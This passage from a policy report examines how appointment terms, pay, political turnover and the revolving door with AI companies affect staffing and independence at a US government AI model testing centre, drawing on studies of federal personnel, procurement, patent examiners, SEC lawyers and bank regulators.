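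The job is temporary, since the "appointment may be extended up to four years without further competition," and the first appointment may be much shorter than that. It is almost certainly a term appointment in the competitive service. LawAI states that direct hires enter that service, and CareerBuilder's *Synthetic Biology Scientist*, an advertisement for what appears to be another NIST post, describes a two-year competitive-service term that can be extended to four. If so, the employee would have the usual appeal rights after the first year, but could not appeal the job's expiry.

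The specialist might have to serve "a 1-year trial period" and would then lose the job without the written public-interest certification that the centre also required for its frontier assessment team. *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service*, the order President Trump signed on 24 April 2025, lets the officials deciding whether to certify consider the person's performance and conduct, the agency's needs, its organisational goals or the government's, and the efficiency of the service. Only the first of these is about how well the person has done the job, so a good evaluator could lose the post because a new leader had decided that the agency needed something else.

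The centre's older advertisements show what the order changed. In January 2025 the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, sought a supervisor for its model evaluations. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025) includes the possible trial period and the same four-year limit but no certification clause, so a manager still had to act to remove a new employee. The duties included checking that AI systems complied with Biden's order on AI. Applications opened on 16 January and closed on 22 January, but Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, so part of the job description was obsolete before applications closed.

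Suppose the cyber specialist started in June 2026 on a two-year appointment. Managers would have to decide by June 2027 whether to certify the specialist and by June 2028 whether to extend the job. Even with the longest extension, the job would end by June 2030, about 17 months after the next presidential inauguration. After the first year, dismissing the specialist between those dates would be fairly difficult, but managers could end the job at each date by doing nothing.

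### Temporary posts are a choice

The centre used the same terms for other important jobs. On the day it advertised the cyber post, it sought a technical staff member for its frontier assessment team at the same salary (NIST, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, 2026). This post needed no existing clearance, and NIST counted experience instead of academic degrees, so an engineer from an AI company could realistically have applied. The centre even put its manager for partnerships with frontier companies on a renewable term, though NIST wanted someone with experience of negotiating formal agreements for that job. Those companies might therefore have to deal with a new negotiator every few years.

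The centre could have made these jobs permanent under direct hire. In October 2024 NIST used direct hire to recruit an AI safety programme and policy analyst for a permanent post supporting the director and other senior leaders (*Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC*, 2024). Less than three months later it offered the supervisor of model evaluations only a temporary job. An agency worried about losing institutional knowledge might have made the supervisor permanent and the analyst temporary.

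The centre may have begun to change its approach in May 2026, when it advertised for a biologist to help lead its tests of chemical and biological risks. NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* mentions a possible "probationary period", which usually applies to new permanent employees, and sets no four-year limit, so the post was probably permanent. It also required a current Top Secret clearance and a lot of coordination with other agencies, both reasons to want someone who will stay.

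Some other NIST jobs are less secure than the centre's. In an April 2026 advertisement, NIST (2026) made the trial period as long as the whole term appointment, so the employee could remain on trial until the job ended. NIST did the same for an engineering post but said it might convert the job to a career appointment without another competition. An AI testing team could use such conversions to keep its best temporary staff, but managers could also deny conversion to anyone who annoyed them.

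### Pay at the centre and at AI companies

The cyber specialist's salary would be between $121,785 and $197,200. Even the top of that range is about two-fifths of what the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns. The gap is much wider for the best-known researchers. According to LawAI, some of them earn seven or eight figures a year. Recruits may also have to sell shares in their former employer.

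Agencies can offer bonuses, but the rules make these least useful for the people who are hardest to recruit. According to the America First Policy Institute, an agency can normally add up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with OPM's approval. For an employee on the 2025 maximum salary of $195,200, a 25 percent bonus would bring total pay to $244,000. A 50 percent bonus would bring it to $292,800, but a separate ceiling limits total pay to $250,600, so OPM's approval adds at most $6,600. OPM can lift the ceiling for some jobs through "critical position pay", which the institute would like it to use for AI roles.

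No bonus on this scale would match an AI company's offer, so the government has to recruit people who want the work for other reasons. LawAI thinks nonprofit staff may be easier to recruit than company staff, because they earn less and tend to be motivated by the public interest. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers may also be available, since they don't yet have company shares and salaries to give up. The pool is smaller still because the centre employs only US citizens and many frontier researchers are foreign nationals.

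### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, the largest current experiment with short federal technology jobs. The program is to recruit cohorts of 1,000 fellows for one or two years of technical work across the government. OPM runs the recruitment centrally, so agencies do not have to pay for their own campaigns, but they do pay the fellows' salaries. Most large agencies are to receive teams of about 30 to 40 people, according to the America First Policy Institute.

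The programme attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, or about 35 for every place in a cohort. This shows that many people will consider a short federal job despite the pay. But expressing interest takes little effort, and the figure doesn't show how many of them could test a frontier model. Better measures would be how many fellows agencies have placed, how many finish their terms, and whether the systems they build still work after they leave.

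The institute wants Congress to give the programme $50 million, which would cover a third of each fellow's salary. For 1,000 fellows, that works out to an average salary of about $150,000. The institute also proposes a part-time reserve of people who would keep their private-sector jobs and serve as special government employees. The reserve would start with the Pentagon, at a cost of $100 million for pay and security clearances.

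A team of 30 to 40 fellows could be nearly as large as the US centre, so even a small share of a cohort would help. But managers from the private sector, rather than career officials, would lead the fellows. If those managers also leave after a year or two, nobody on the team will remember why their predecessors made their choices. The institute also asks Congress to protect the centre's mission from political turnover, but one-year terms would change the centre's staff much more often than elections change the president.

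### What short terms cost

The most obvious objection is that an agency keeps losing what its people have learned. How much it loses depends on how long they stay and how well the agency plans for their departure. Suppose a new evaluator needs three months to learn the agency's systems, and hiring a replacement takes six months, the top of LawAI's usual range. The table shows the share of time that a fully trained person would fill the post.

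| Length of stay | Hiring starts when the evaluator leaves | Replacement is ready on the day |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 75% |
| Two years | 70% | 88% |
| Four years | 83% | 94% |
| Ten years | 93% | 98% |

One-year terms look wasteful on these assumptions, while four-year terms do fairly well if the agency recruits each successor early. Fixed terms make early recruitment easier because a manager knows the leaving date years ahead, whereas a permanent employee may resign with two weeks' notice. The comparison also overstates the advantage of permanent jobs if AI specialists would leave them after three years rather than ten. But early recruitment requires a budget for the successor and permission to hire, and NIST was not hiring for any of the centre's teams in September 2026.

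The table measures only time, not the unwritten knowledge and company contacts that an agency loses when an evaluator leaves. An agency could keep more of these by giving permanent posts to a few people who maintain the tests and classified records, and by staggering everyone else's terms. It could also call back former staff. Under LawAI's proposal for a national reserve, experts who already had security clearances would train together and return to government in an emergency. Former centre staff would be natural members.

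Renewal creates a different problem. An evaluator whose term is about to run out may write more cautiously if the only official who can extend it wants a softer report, even if that official never threatens dismissal. Letting a term expire also leaves less evidence than a dismissal, because the agency does not have to give a reason.

Defenders of short terms can reply that AI evaluators are unusually hard to pressure with the threat of losing their jobs, because someone who could more than double their salary by leaving has little financial reason to stay in government. This argument is fair for engineers from AI companies, but weaker for a biologist or measurement scientist with fewer outside offers, or for anyone who took the job because they believe it matters. An evaluator may also feel independent of the government because an AI company is ready to hire them, and the centre may be testing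 that company's models.

A single four-year term with no renewal would remove much of managers' leverage over evaluators. Managers could still dismiss an unsuitable recruit in the first year, but after that the evaluator could gain only a good reference by pleasing them. The agency would lose some excellent people after four years, though it could let them compete for permanent posts. The centre's February 2026 terms give managers much more control by letting them end the job at the end of the trial year and whenever an extension falls due.

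## Does job protection preserve expertise when the presidency changes hands?

When a new president takes office, most federal career staff stay. Those who leave are mainly senior executives, some of whom disagree with the new administration or expect it to ignore them. These findings come from personnel records that end in 2019 or earlier, before the large staff losses of 2025 and 2026. No one seems to have compared AI evaluators who have job protection with those who don't, so the evidence comes from other kinds of government work.

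### Who leaves after an election

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records for 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data and identified the party of about two million of the 2.9 million employees. About 80 percent of political appointees were Democrats under Presidents Clinton and Obama, and about 30 percent under Presidents Bush and Trump. Among career staff, the share of Democrats changed by only about 0.2 percentage points with the president's party.

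The share was just as stable among non-political staff in the excepted service, although new hires there leaned slightly towards the president's party. If an agency hired evaluators under Schedule A, its staff would therefore probably not change with the presidency.

The party balance could stay steady despite high turnover if agencies replaced the people who left with others who held similar views. Spenkuch and colleagues checked this and found no meaningful rise in departures around transitions, except among career senior executives in the last months of Obama's presidency. Their data are weaker on new staff. Employees they could not match to a voter record averaged about seven years of service, compared with eleven for those they could match, and most people in a young AI office have served much less than seven.

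Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, tracked departures among 3.5 million civilian employees outside the Defense Department from 1988 to 2011. They compared a president's first year with other years, controlling for age, education, occupation, agency and local unemployment. In an average year, 8 percent of career senior executives and 4.4 percent of staff in the top three grades of the general pay scale left the government. In a president's first year, the rate for senior executives was 1.6 percentage points higher, an increase of about a fifth, or roughly 110 extra departures across the government. The rate for supervisors rose by 0.2 points, and the rate for the rest of the workforce did not rise.

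The effect was larger in agencies whose outlook differed from the president's. In some agencies, politics raised departures of senior executives by an estimated 31 percent over the first three years of an administration. Bolton and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that officials value their pay, the policy their agency carries out, and their own influence over it. A new president can quickly take away a senior executive's influence, while a junior analyst has little influence to lose.

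These records have two gaps that matter for AI testing. They leave out people in classified roles and sensitive occupations, and they count anyone who disappears from the data as having left the government, even if the person moved to an agency the data do not cover, such as the CIA. An evaluator with a Top Secret clearance might well make such a move, and the testing team would lose that person but the government would not.

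Researchers need to know individual officials' views to tell whether those who disagree with the president are more likely to leave. In *Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service*, Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker used a 2014 survey in which career executives described their own politics, then tracked 821 of them from March 2015 to July 2017. Of these, 285 (35 percent) left. Ideology did not predict departure before the 2016 election, but afterwards liberals were more likely to leave than conservatives.

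The timing of the departures is harder to interpret. Seventy-seven executives left between September and November 2016, about 26 a month, compared with about seven a month before then and nine a month in the next eight months. Most of that three-month period was before the election. Some executives may have wanted to avoid training another set of political appointees, and about half of those surveyed were already eligible to retire. Doherty and colleagues also switched from government personnel records to a commercial staff directory around then, which could account for part of the jump. Only 26 percent of career executives answered the original survey, though those who did resembled the rest.

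All these executives were career staff, and protection against dismissal did not stop them from resigning or new leaders from encouraging them to go. A scientist at the Interior Department said that the first Trump administration had moved him from a policy job on adapting to climate change to an accounting office. President Nixon's staff had circulated a manual that recommended similar methods, such as giving an unwanted executive a project with constant travel. A president can therefore open up senior posts without dismissing anyone, then fill them with more sympathetic career officials.

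Where job protection is weaker, a new government can replace many more of the staff. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco studied schools in Brazil after close elections. Places where a party barely won tend to resemble places where it barely lost, so a later difference in their schools is more likely to come from the change of government. Spenkuch and colleagues cite the Brazilian study as evidence that replacing public employees does real harm. They also caution that such research has concentrated on developing countries, where politicians may find it easier to interfere with the bureaucracy. The Brazilian study supports protecting the people who deliver a service, but it describes more political replacement than American career staff had experienced in the years these studies cover.

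### Retention over a four-year term

Small differences in annual departure rates add up over a presidential term. The table illustrates this by showing what share of a group of staff would remain if the same percentage left every year, compared with fixed four-year terms that everyone completes. It is not a forecast for any agency.

| Staffing arrangement | After one year | After two years | After three years | After four years |
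|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent posts, 10% leave each year | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| Permanent posts, 25% leave each year | 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% |
| Four-year terms, all starting together | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Four-year terms, a quarter ending each year | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Four-year terms starting together, half the staff kept on | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If nobody resigns early, fixed terms look best until the end of the fourth year, when the whole group leaves at once. An agency can avoid this by staggering the terms, so that three-quarters of the team is always there to train the newcomers, or by keeping some people on after their terms end. The US centre advertised several four-year jobs on the same day in February 2026, so the people hired could all reach the limit at about the same time unless managers plan for it.

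Staggered terms prevent a sudden loss of staff, but the staff still lack long experience. If a team with permanent posts replaces a quarter of its staff every year, about a third of its members will eventually have served for at least four years, because the people who like the work stay on. A team with staggered, nonrenewable four-year terms has the same turnover, but none of its members will have served that long.

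Averages can also be misleading in a very small team. Suppose six evaluators hold permanent posts and each decides independently whether to leave. If each has a 10 percent chance of leaving per year, the chance that all six will have left after four years is about one in 600. At 25 percent, it is about one in ten. The real risk is probably higher, because colleagues often leave for the same reason, such as a disliked new director or an AI company hiring a whole group.

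The effect of an ordinary election looks small beside these differences. At the rates Bolton and colleagues found for career senior executives, about 73 of every 100 would still be in government after four years if the president stayed the same, and about 72 if the president changed. In the agencies most at odds with the president, just over two-thirds would remain. An AI testing team that loses a quarter of its staff to industry every year would lose a far larger share over the same period.

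### Programmes run by appointees and by career managers

Keeping experienced people is useful only if they do the work better. The best-known test of this compares managers. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office and the agencies scored almost every federal programme out of 100 by answering 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about it. Half the score depended on results, and the rest on the programme's purpose and design, planning and management.

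For *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), Lewis collected the scores of 614 programmes and the backgrounds of the 245 officials who headed the bureaus running them.

| | Career managers | Appointees in the Senior Executive Service | Appointees confirmed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in post | 38 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
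| Had managed in the private sector | 4% | 52% | 46% |
| Average programme score | 70 | 59 | 64 |

Appointees tended to run larger bureaus and more expensive programmes, which may be harder to manage. When Lewis allowed for each programme's type and size and the politics when it began, appointees' programmes still scored 5 to 6 points lower. The gap is modest, and Lewis compares it to moving from the 5th percentile of programmes to the 10th.

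Career managers' experience in the bureau and longer tenure seemed to explain the gap. Managers who had worked in the bureau before scored about 4 to 6 points higher, and each additional ten months in charge added 2 to 2.5 points, until the benefit faded after seven to ten years. Higher degrees and private-sector management experience made no clear difference. Appointees had one strength. Experience in Congress or the White House raised a programme's marks for purpose and design by 13 to 14.5 points out of 100, in a section that asked, among other things, whether the programme's purpose was clear. Political experience seems to help a leader explain what a programme is for, but Lewis found no sign that it improved the programme's overall score.

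*The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) later extended the analysis to all 1,016 graded programmes. Programmes under appointees scored about 5 to 7 points lower than those under career managers. Programmes under appointees who had worked for the president's campaign or party scored another 9 to 13 points lower.

That second result depends on only 16 managers who had worked for the campaign or the party. Eight of them came from the campaign staff and ran 57 programmes between them. When Gallo and Lewis compared programmes within the same department, the additional gap shrank to between 4 and 6 points and could plausibly have been due to chance. It is reasonable to be wary of appointing a campaign worker to run a technical agency, but these numbers do not show how much harm it would do.

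The scores are also open to doubt. In a survey of career executives who had taken part in the grading, only about 18 percent said the scores generally or almost always reflected real differences between programmes in their agency. Twice as many said the scores rarely did so or had no connection to performance. Gallo and Lewis repeated the analysis using only the agencies where most executives thought the scores reflected real differences at least some of the time, and the gap between appointees and career managers remained. The scores may also have been politically biased, since conservative agencies scored higher under a Republican president. But a White House that wanted to manipulate the scores would presumably have favoured its own appointees, in which case the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

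The follow-up study weakened the explanation based on experience. An additional year in the job now added only about 0.7 points, and previous work in the bureau made no clear difference. The study also weakened the case for giving the director of the US centre a fixed term. In 2007, Lewis had found that programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. In the larger sample the advantage was about 5 points, and it disappeared when Gallo and Lewis used only the more reliable scores.

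Together, the two studies support choosing career managers over political appointees, particularly appointees who got the job through a campaign. They support job protection less directly. Career managers were harder to dismiss than appointees, but they also differed in how agencies had selected them, what they had done before and how long they stayed. Most staff under both kinds of manager were protected career employees.

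### Protected staff who disagree with the president

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a study of procurement officers, who choose the government's suppliers and check that they deliver. Like other career staff, these officers usually stay when the White House changes hands, so many spend years working for a president from the other party. Spenkuch and colleagues examined whether they do the job as well during those years.

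They linked 15,187 officers to about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction between 2004 and 2019. For each contract they calculated the cost overrun, which is the amount by which the final cost exceeded the original price, as a share of that price. They then estimated an equation of this form:

overrun = β × aligned + officer effect + month effect + error

"Aligned" is 1 if the officer belonged to the president's party when the contract began and 0 if not. The officer effect removes lasting differences between people, so a careful Democrat is not compared with a careless Republican. The month effect removes anything that affected all contracts in a given month, such as a recession. β is the remaining change in the same officer's results when the president's party changes.

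Cost overruns averaged 18.6 percent of a contract's original price, and they were about 1.1 percentage points lower when the contracting officer and the president belonged to the same party. On a $1 million contract, a mismatch would add about $11,000 to an average overrun of $186,000. The effect was concentrated in contracts worth at least $25,000, where officers have more discretion. It appeared around both the change from Bush to Obama and the change from Obama to Trump. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late under a mismatched officer.

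The reason for this may be lower morale among mismatched officers. In surveys, federal employees reported making more effort and identifying more with their agency's mission when their party held the White House. Agencies do not seem to have caused this by giving mismatched officers more or harder work.

This is a drawback of protecting career staff from political replacement, and it supports the argument that officials should share the president's aims. The size of the effect is less certain for other agencies. The study covers only two changes of president and leaves out the Defense Department. It also relies on party registration, which a data company had to guess in fifteen states, although the results hold without those states. Officers with no party affiliation, who might have been the least affected, do not help identify the effect.

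Replacing mismatched officers would not necessarily save a president money. The study compares experienced officers with themselves, whereas a replacement who shared the president's politics would usually know less about the job. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) examines how an office's competence affects its federal contracts. Because a well-run office may attract good staff for the same reasons that its contracts go well, the paper uses the deaths of certain employees, which change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. More competent offices had fewer delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations, and cooperation among colleagues appeared to be an important reason. A president who replaced a whole office to improve morale could easily lose more through inexperience than the better morale saved.

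If mismatched staff work less hard because they no longer identify with the mission, leaders might recover some of that effort without dismissing anyone, by involving them in decisions. A threat of dismissal might also make them work harder, but the procurement study cannot show whether it would, because nearly all the officers had job protection throughout.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, estimated that science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026. McKenzie, who reported the figure, attributes the losses to efforts to shrink the federal service. The Partnership also found that the number of political appointees had risen during Trump's second term.

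The figure equals about 5 percent of all civilian employees in the executive branch in September 2024, so the Partnership's definition of a science agency is probably broad and includes many people who are not scientists. The period also includes more than four months before Trump returned to office. Some people would have left anyway, since about 6 percent of federal employees left in an average year between 1988 and 2011. The total does not show how many people resigned, retired or lost their jobs, or how many had full job protection.

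Even with these reservations, the losses are hard to reconcile with the earlier view that elections barely disturb the career service. The earlier studies cover periods when presidents mostly changed the leadership and left the rest of the workforce in place, so they could not show what would happen if a president set out to shrink the workforce.

Job protection limits an agency's power to dismiss individuals, but it was never designed to stop the agency from abolishing their posts. An evaluator with full appeal rights might therefore have been protected from a manager who disliked a test result and still have lost the job in a layoff.

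The protection was also easier to remove than many employees had assumed. The June 2026 order took it away from about 8,000 people without Congress changing the law. Up to 816 of them worked in posts that support science and technology, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Rapid Analysis Highlights Further Damage to Federal Science* (2026). The group opposes the order and published its count the next day, so the number is best treated as a rough upper estimate. These people lost their job protection, not their jobs, so they should not be added to the 118,000.

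The government was short of technical staff even before the losses. *Expanding STEM Talent in the Federal Workforce*, published by the president's council of science advisers (PCAST) in October 2024, warned of a critical shortage. Only 10.2 percent of federal staff in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were under 30, compared with 20.2 percent of American science and engineering workers with a degree. Dismissing probationary employees in 2025 probably widened this gap, because recent recruits tend to be younger than other staff.

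The council also reported success with short appointments. The US Digital Corps places early-career technologists in federal agencies for two years. Of those who joined in 2022, 97 percent completed the two years, and 95 percent of that group planned to stay in the civil service. If they all did, the government would have kept about 92 of every 100, a higher share than many permanent jobs would retain. This suggests that an agency can use fixed terms without losing expertise if people can move into a lasting job at the end. But these fellows were early in their careers, and the 95 percent figure measures plans made before the losses began, not later employment.

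The events of 2025 and 2026 do not show that job protection is useless. Judging its effect would require departure rates for protected and unprotected people doing the same work. The dismissals of probationary staff allow a good comparison, because employees whose first year ended in January 2025 had much stronger rights than colleagues whose first year ended in March. If the January group stayed at a much higher rate, protection preserved expertise even during a deliberate reduction. If both groups left at similar rates, pressure to resign or the general atmosphere probably mattered more.

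The events have also given recruits less reason to trust a promise of job security. The argument that tenure encourages people to develop expertise depends on their believing they will keep the job. An engineer considering a career post at the US centre now has to allow for a layoff, a reclassification or a court ruling that weakens the protection. Restoring the old rules would not immediately restore confidence in them, since a later president could try to remove them again.

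### How far the evidence applies to AI testing

The findings on departures after elections probably apply fairly well to the US centre's technical staff, at least if a future transition is an ordinary one. An evaluation engineer is more like the specialists in the upper pay grades, who stayed at their usual rate, than like the senior executives who left. Paul Christiano stayed at the centre while its directors changed, which is consistent with this pattern, but the centre's record involves too few people to confirm it.

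Low departure rates in the average federal job are weaker evidence about AI evaluators, because most federal employees don't have an AI company offering to double or triple their pay. Bolton and colleagues used local unemployment as a rough measure of outside opportunities and found that a five-percentage-point difference in unemployment changed annual departures by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. But unemployment in a researcher's home state poorly measures demand for people who can test frontier models.

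Evaluators with good job options elsewhere would probably be the most likely to leave. Bertelli and Lewis (2013), in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, used a large survey of federal executives from 2007 and 2008 to study who intended to leave. Executives with outside job options were more likely to plan a departure, unless they had invested heavily in skills specific to their agency. Executives were also more likely to plan to leave when senior staff in their agency had little influence over policy. Intentions predict departures imperfectly, but both findings are discouraging for the centre, because much of its staff's knowledge is useful to AI companies and officials have often made decisions without drawing on it.

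The studies of programme scores apply better to the director than to the evaluators, because they compare bureau heads and the scores depend on clear goals and sound management, not accurate measurement. A career manager's advantage may also be smaller at the centre than in an older agency. The centre has existed only since late 2023, so nobody has had a decade to learn how it works. A scientist from elsewhere in NIST would know the parent organisation well but might know less about frontier models than an outside candidate. The best choice could be a career appointee who came from outside and stayed for several years, but that combination was too rare in the data to study separately.

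Procurement is a closer match to evaluation in one respect, since both require skilled judgements that superiors cannot easily check. The morale effect was largest in complex contracts, and designing a test for a new kind of AI model depends at least as much on effort and care. An evaluator who thinks the administration has no interest in safety may stop looking for hard-to-find failures that an enthusiastic colleague would have found. The effect could be stronger at the centre than in procurement, because many evaluators chose the field for its mission.

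But party membership may be a poor measure of that kind of disagreement. Republicans and Democrats have both wanted the centre to test models, and both have objected when it stopped publishing the results. An evaluator might work happily for a president from the other party who took the tests seriously, but lose interest under one from their own party who ignored them. The centre's staff are probably aligned with leaders more by whether those leaders want the findings than by how the staff vote. If so, a president could get most of the benefit of alignment by using the centre's work, without replacing its staff.

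The Brazilian evidence is the least comparable to the centre, because a school can compare test scores across many classrooms and recruit from a large pool of teachers. If a new government replaced a few teachers in each school, the others could keep teaching. A team of six AI evaluators has far fewer people to cover for a departure, and a replacement may need a clearance that takes a year. Replacing one person is therefore likely to cause more disruption on average at the centre, but the disruption would also vary more, since losing one evaluator might do little harm and losing another might end a whole line of testing.

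## How appointment type affects capture by industry and by politicians

An AI evaluator on a two-year term will soon need another job, and the best-paid ones are likely to be at the companies whose models they have been testing. Critics call the movement of staff between government and industry the revolving door, and fear that it makes officials lenient. Studies of several American agencies found this leniency in some cases, but in others the officials who later left for industry had been tougher than their colleagues.

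### Two accounts of officials who expect industry jobs

The pessimistic account is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. They may do this without any deal, just to avoid annoying a possible employer. If this account is right, officials who later join industry should have been more lenient than those who stayed, especially towards the firms that hired them. They should also have been more lenient when those firms were recruiting.

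The optimistic account is that officials who want industry jobs work harder, because a strong record makes them worth hiring. If so, officials who later leave for industry should be tougher than their colleagues. In a less flattering version, officials also favour complicated rules because companies will later pay them for help with those rules.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) explains that the way the prospect of a company job influences officials may depend on why companies hire them. Officials have a reason to acquire and display technical knowledge if companies hire for it, but a reason to make friends if companies want someone to influence former colleagues. An AI agency employs people of both kinds. A company might hire its engineers to build better tests and its partnerships managers for their government contacts.

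### Patent examiners and SEC lawyers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. Law firms file most applications on behalf of inventors and hire many former examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about a million applications to the examiners who decided them, the firms that filed them and the firms that later hired the examiners. Within each technical specialty, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so an examiner cannot easily help a favourite firm by choosing its strongest applications.

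In its most demanding form, their estimate uses an equation like this:

grant = β × hired + examiner effect + firm effect + year effect + error

"Grant" is 1 if the examiner approved the patent, and "hired" is 1 if the firm that filed the application later hired that examiner. The examiner effect removes lasting differences between strict and generous examiners, and the firm effect does the same for firms with strong and weak applications. β therefore measures how much more often examiners approved applications from their future employers. It was about 8.5 percentage points in this version and up to 11.9 points with fewer controls. The average approval rate was 63 percent.

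Several further results make it less likely that examiners approved more of these firms' patents, and later joined the firms, simply because they admired their work. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to find work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the office were not. The patents examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality.

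Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, behaved differently. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

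Lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm that did a typical amount of this defence work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile won 28 percent higher damages and were about 7 percent more likely to seek criminal proceedings or charge the chief executive. Some results suggested leniency, as enforcement was weaker on some measures among lawyers who were based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, and later joined these specialist firms. It was also weaker among those who joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

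One difference between the two agencies is how visible the work is. An SEC lawyer fights a public case against opponents who can see the lawyer's skill and may later want to hire them. A junior patent examiner makes many decisions that few people notice, and busy supervisors mostly approve them without much checking. The SEC study has a large gap, because it covers only cases the SEC brought. A lawyer could have helped a future employer's client by not bringing a case, just as an AI evaluator could help a company by not running a test its model would fail.

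The SEC study has a result that bears on fixed terms, although neither study compares types of appointment. If people become lenient as they prepare to leave, their enforcement should be weaker in their last year. When deHaan and colleagues tested this, they did not report the last year among the situations in which enforcement was weaker.

### Bank regulators and a salary threshold

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of current and former bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for the private sector during periods of strict enforcement, and more people joined the regulatory agencies too. They reasoned that fewer regulators would leave in those periods if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The findings fit the idea that people learn the rules in government and then sell that knowledge.

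The evidence is indirect, because banks may need more experts when regulators are strict. Lucca and colleagues say their test cannot rule out favours in individual cases. They also found that the best-educated regulators left soonest. Stays had become shorter too: about 88 percent of regulators who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. An agency that hires on four-year terms may therefore not lose people much sooner than one that offers permanent jobs.

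These studies can identify people who wanted industry jobs only once those people have taken them. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) detects that interest while people still work in government. Federal law bars senior employees from contacting their former agency on official matters for a year after they leave, and employees count as senior once their basic salary reaches a set threshold. Someone who might want an industry job later can avoid the ban by earning slightly less than the threshold.

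Payroll records for 22 million federal employees show unusual clusters of people just below the ban's salary threshold in 35 agencies. In those agencies, an estimated 31 percent of staff responded to the threshold, giving up about $11,000 each, for example by passing up promotions. The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and clustering appeared there only after the exemption ended. This is strong evidence that many senior officials care about future industry jobs and will accept lower pay to protect them.

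The evidence that this makes them lenient is weaker. A typical agency with clustering imposed 51 percent fewer paperwork regulations than other agencies, and its rules were less burdensome. But as Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge, these agencies may differ in other ways that reduce regulation, and fewer rules could be good for the public. By contrast, *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) later found that senior regulators who had moved between the sectors regulated more and enforced more strictly than colleagues who had not.

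The 2023 draft also estimated that abolishing the one-year ban would raise leniency by 1.3 percent and recruitment by 0.1 percent. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the research, gives almost 3 percent and 0.07 percent. The leniency estimate evidently depends on how the model is built, but in both versions the ban discourages hardly anyone from joining the government. That may not hold for AI evaluators, who have unusually good alternatives. The ban's pay threshold counts only basic pay, without bonuses or local supplements, so most of the US centre's engineers probably fall below it anyway.

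People hired from industry raise a different concern, since they may sympathise with former colleagues even if they do not want another job there. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who did not. More recent research on SEC staff who review company filings is less reassuring. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* states that professional loyalties may outlast cooling-off periods, which are usually one or two years.

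### What is different about AI testing

Patent examiners can look for work at many law firms across the country. An evaluator who wants to keep working on the most advanced AI models has only a handful of possible employers, and most of them make models that the US centre tests. An evaluator who annoys one company could lose access to a large share of the available jobs. But these companies are also rivals, so a severe report on one might impress another.

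Staff at the US centre also have more to gain financially from moving to industry than patent examiners do. A patent examiner with two years' service earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 including incentive pay, while a newly qualified patent attorney can make up to $160,000. A software engineer at a leading AI company typically earns at least $300,000 a year more than the US centre can pay. Much of the engineer's pay may be in shares, so someone who expects to join a company has a reason to care about its value before joining. A government report that the company's newest model is unsafe could reduce that value.

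The patent study suggests that leniency is worst when employers are hiring, which is a bad sign for AI testing at present. But the optimistic account has some support here, because AI companies need people who can find dangerous behaviour in a model before its release, and an evaluator who misses it isn't a very attractive recruit. This should encourage engineers to be thorough, but it has less effect on managers whom a company would hire mainly for their contacts.

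The US centre has published almost no results since June 2026, which weakens that incentive. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw can now show that skill mainly to colleagues, officials and the company that made the model, and other possible employers may never hear of it. The lack of publication may therefore have increased the risk of industry capture as well as political capture.

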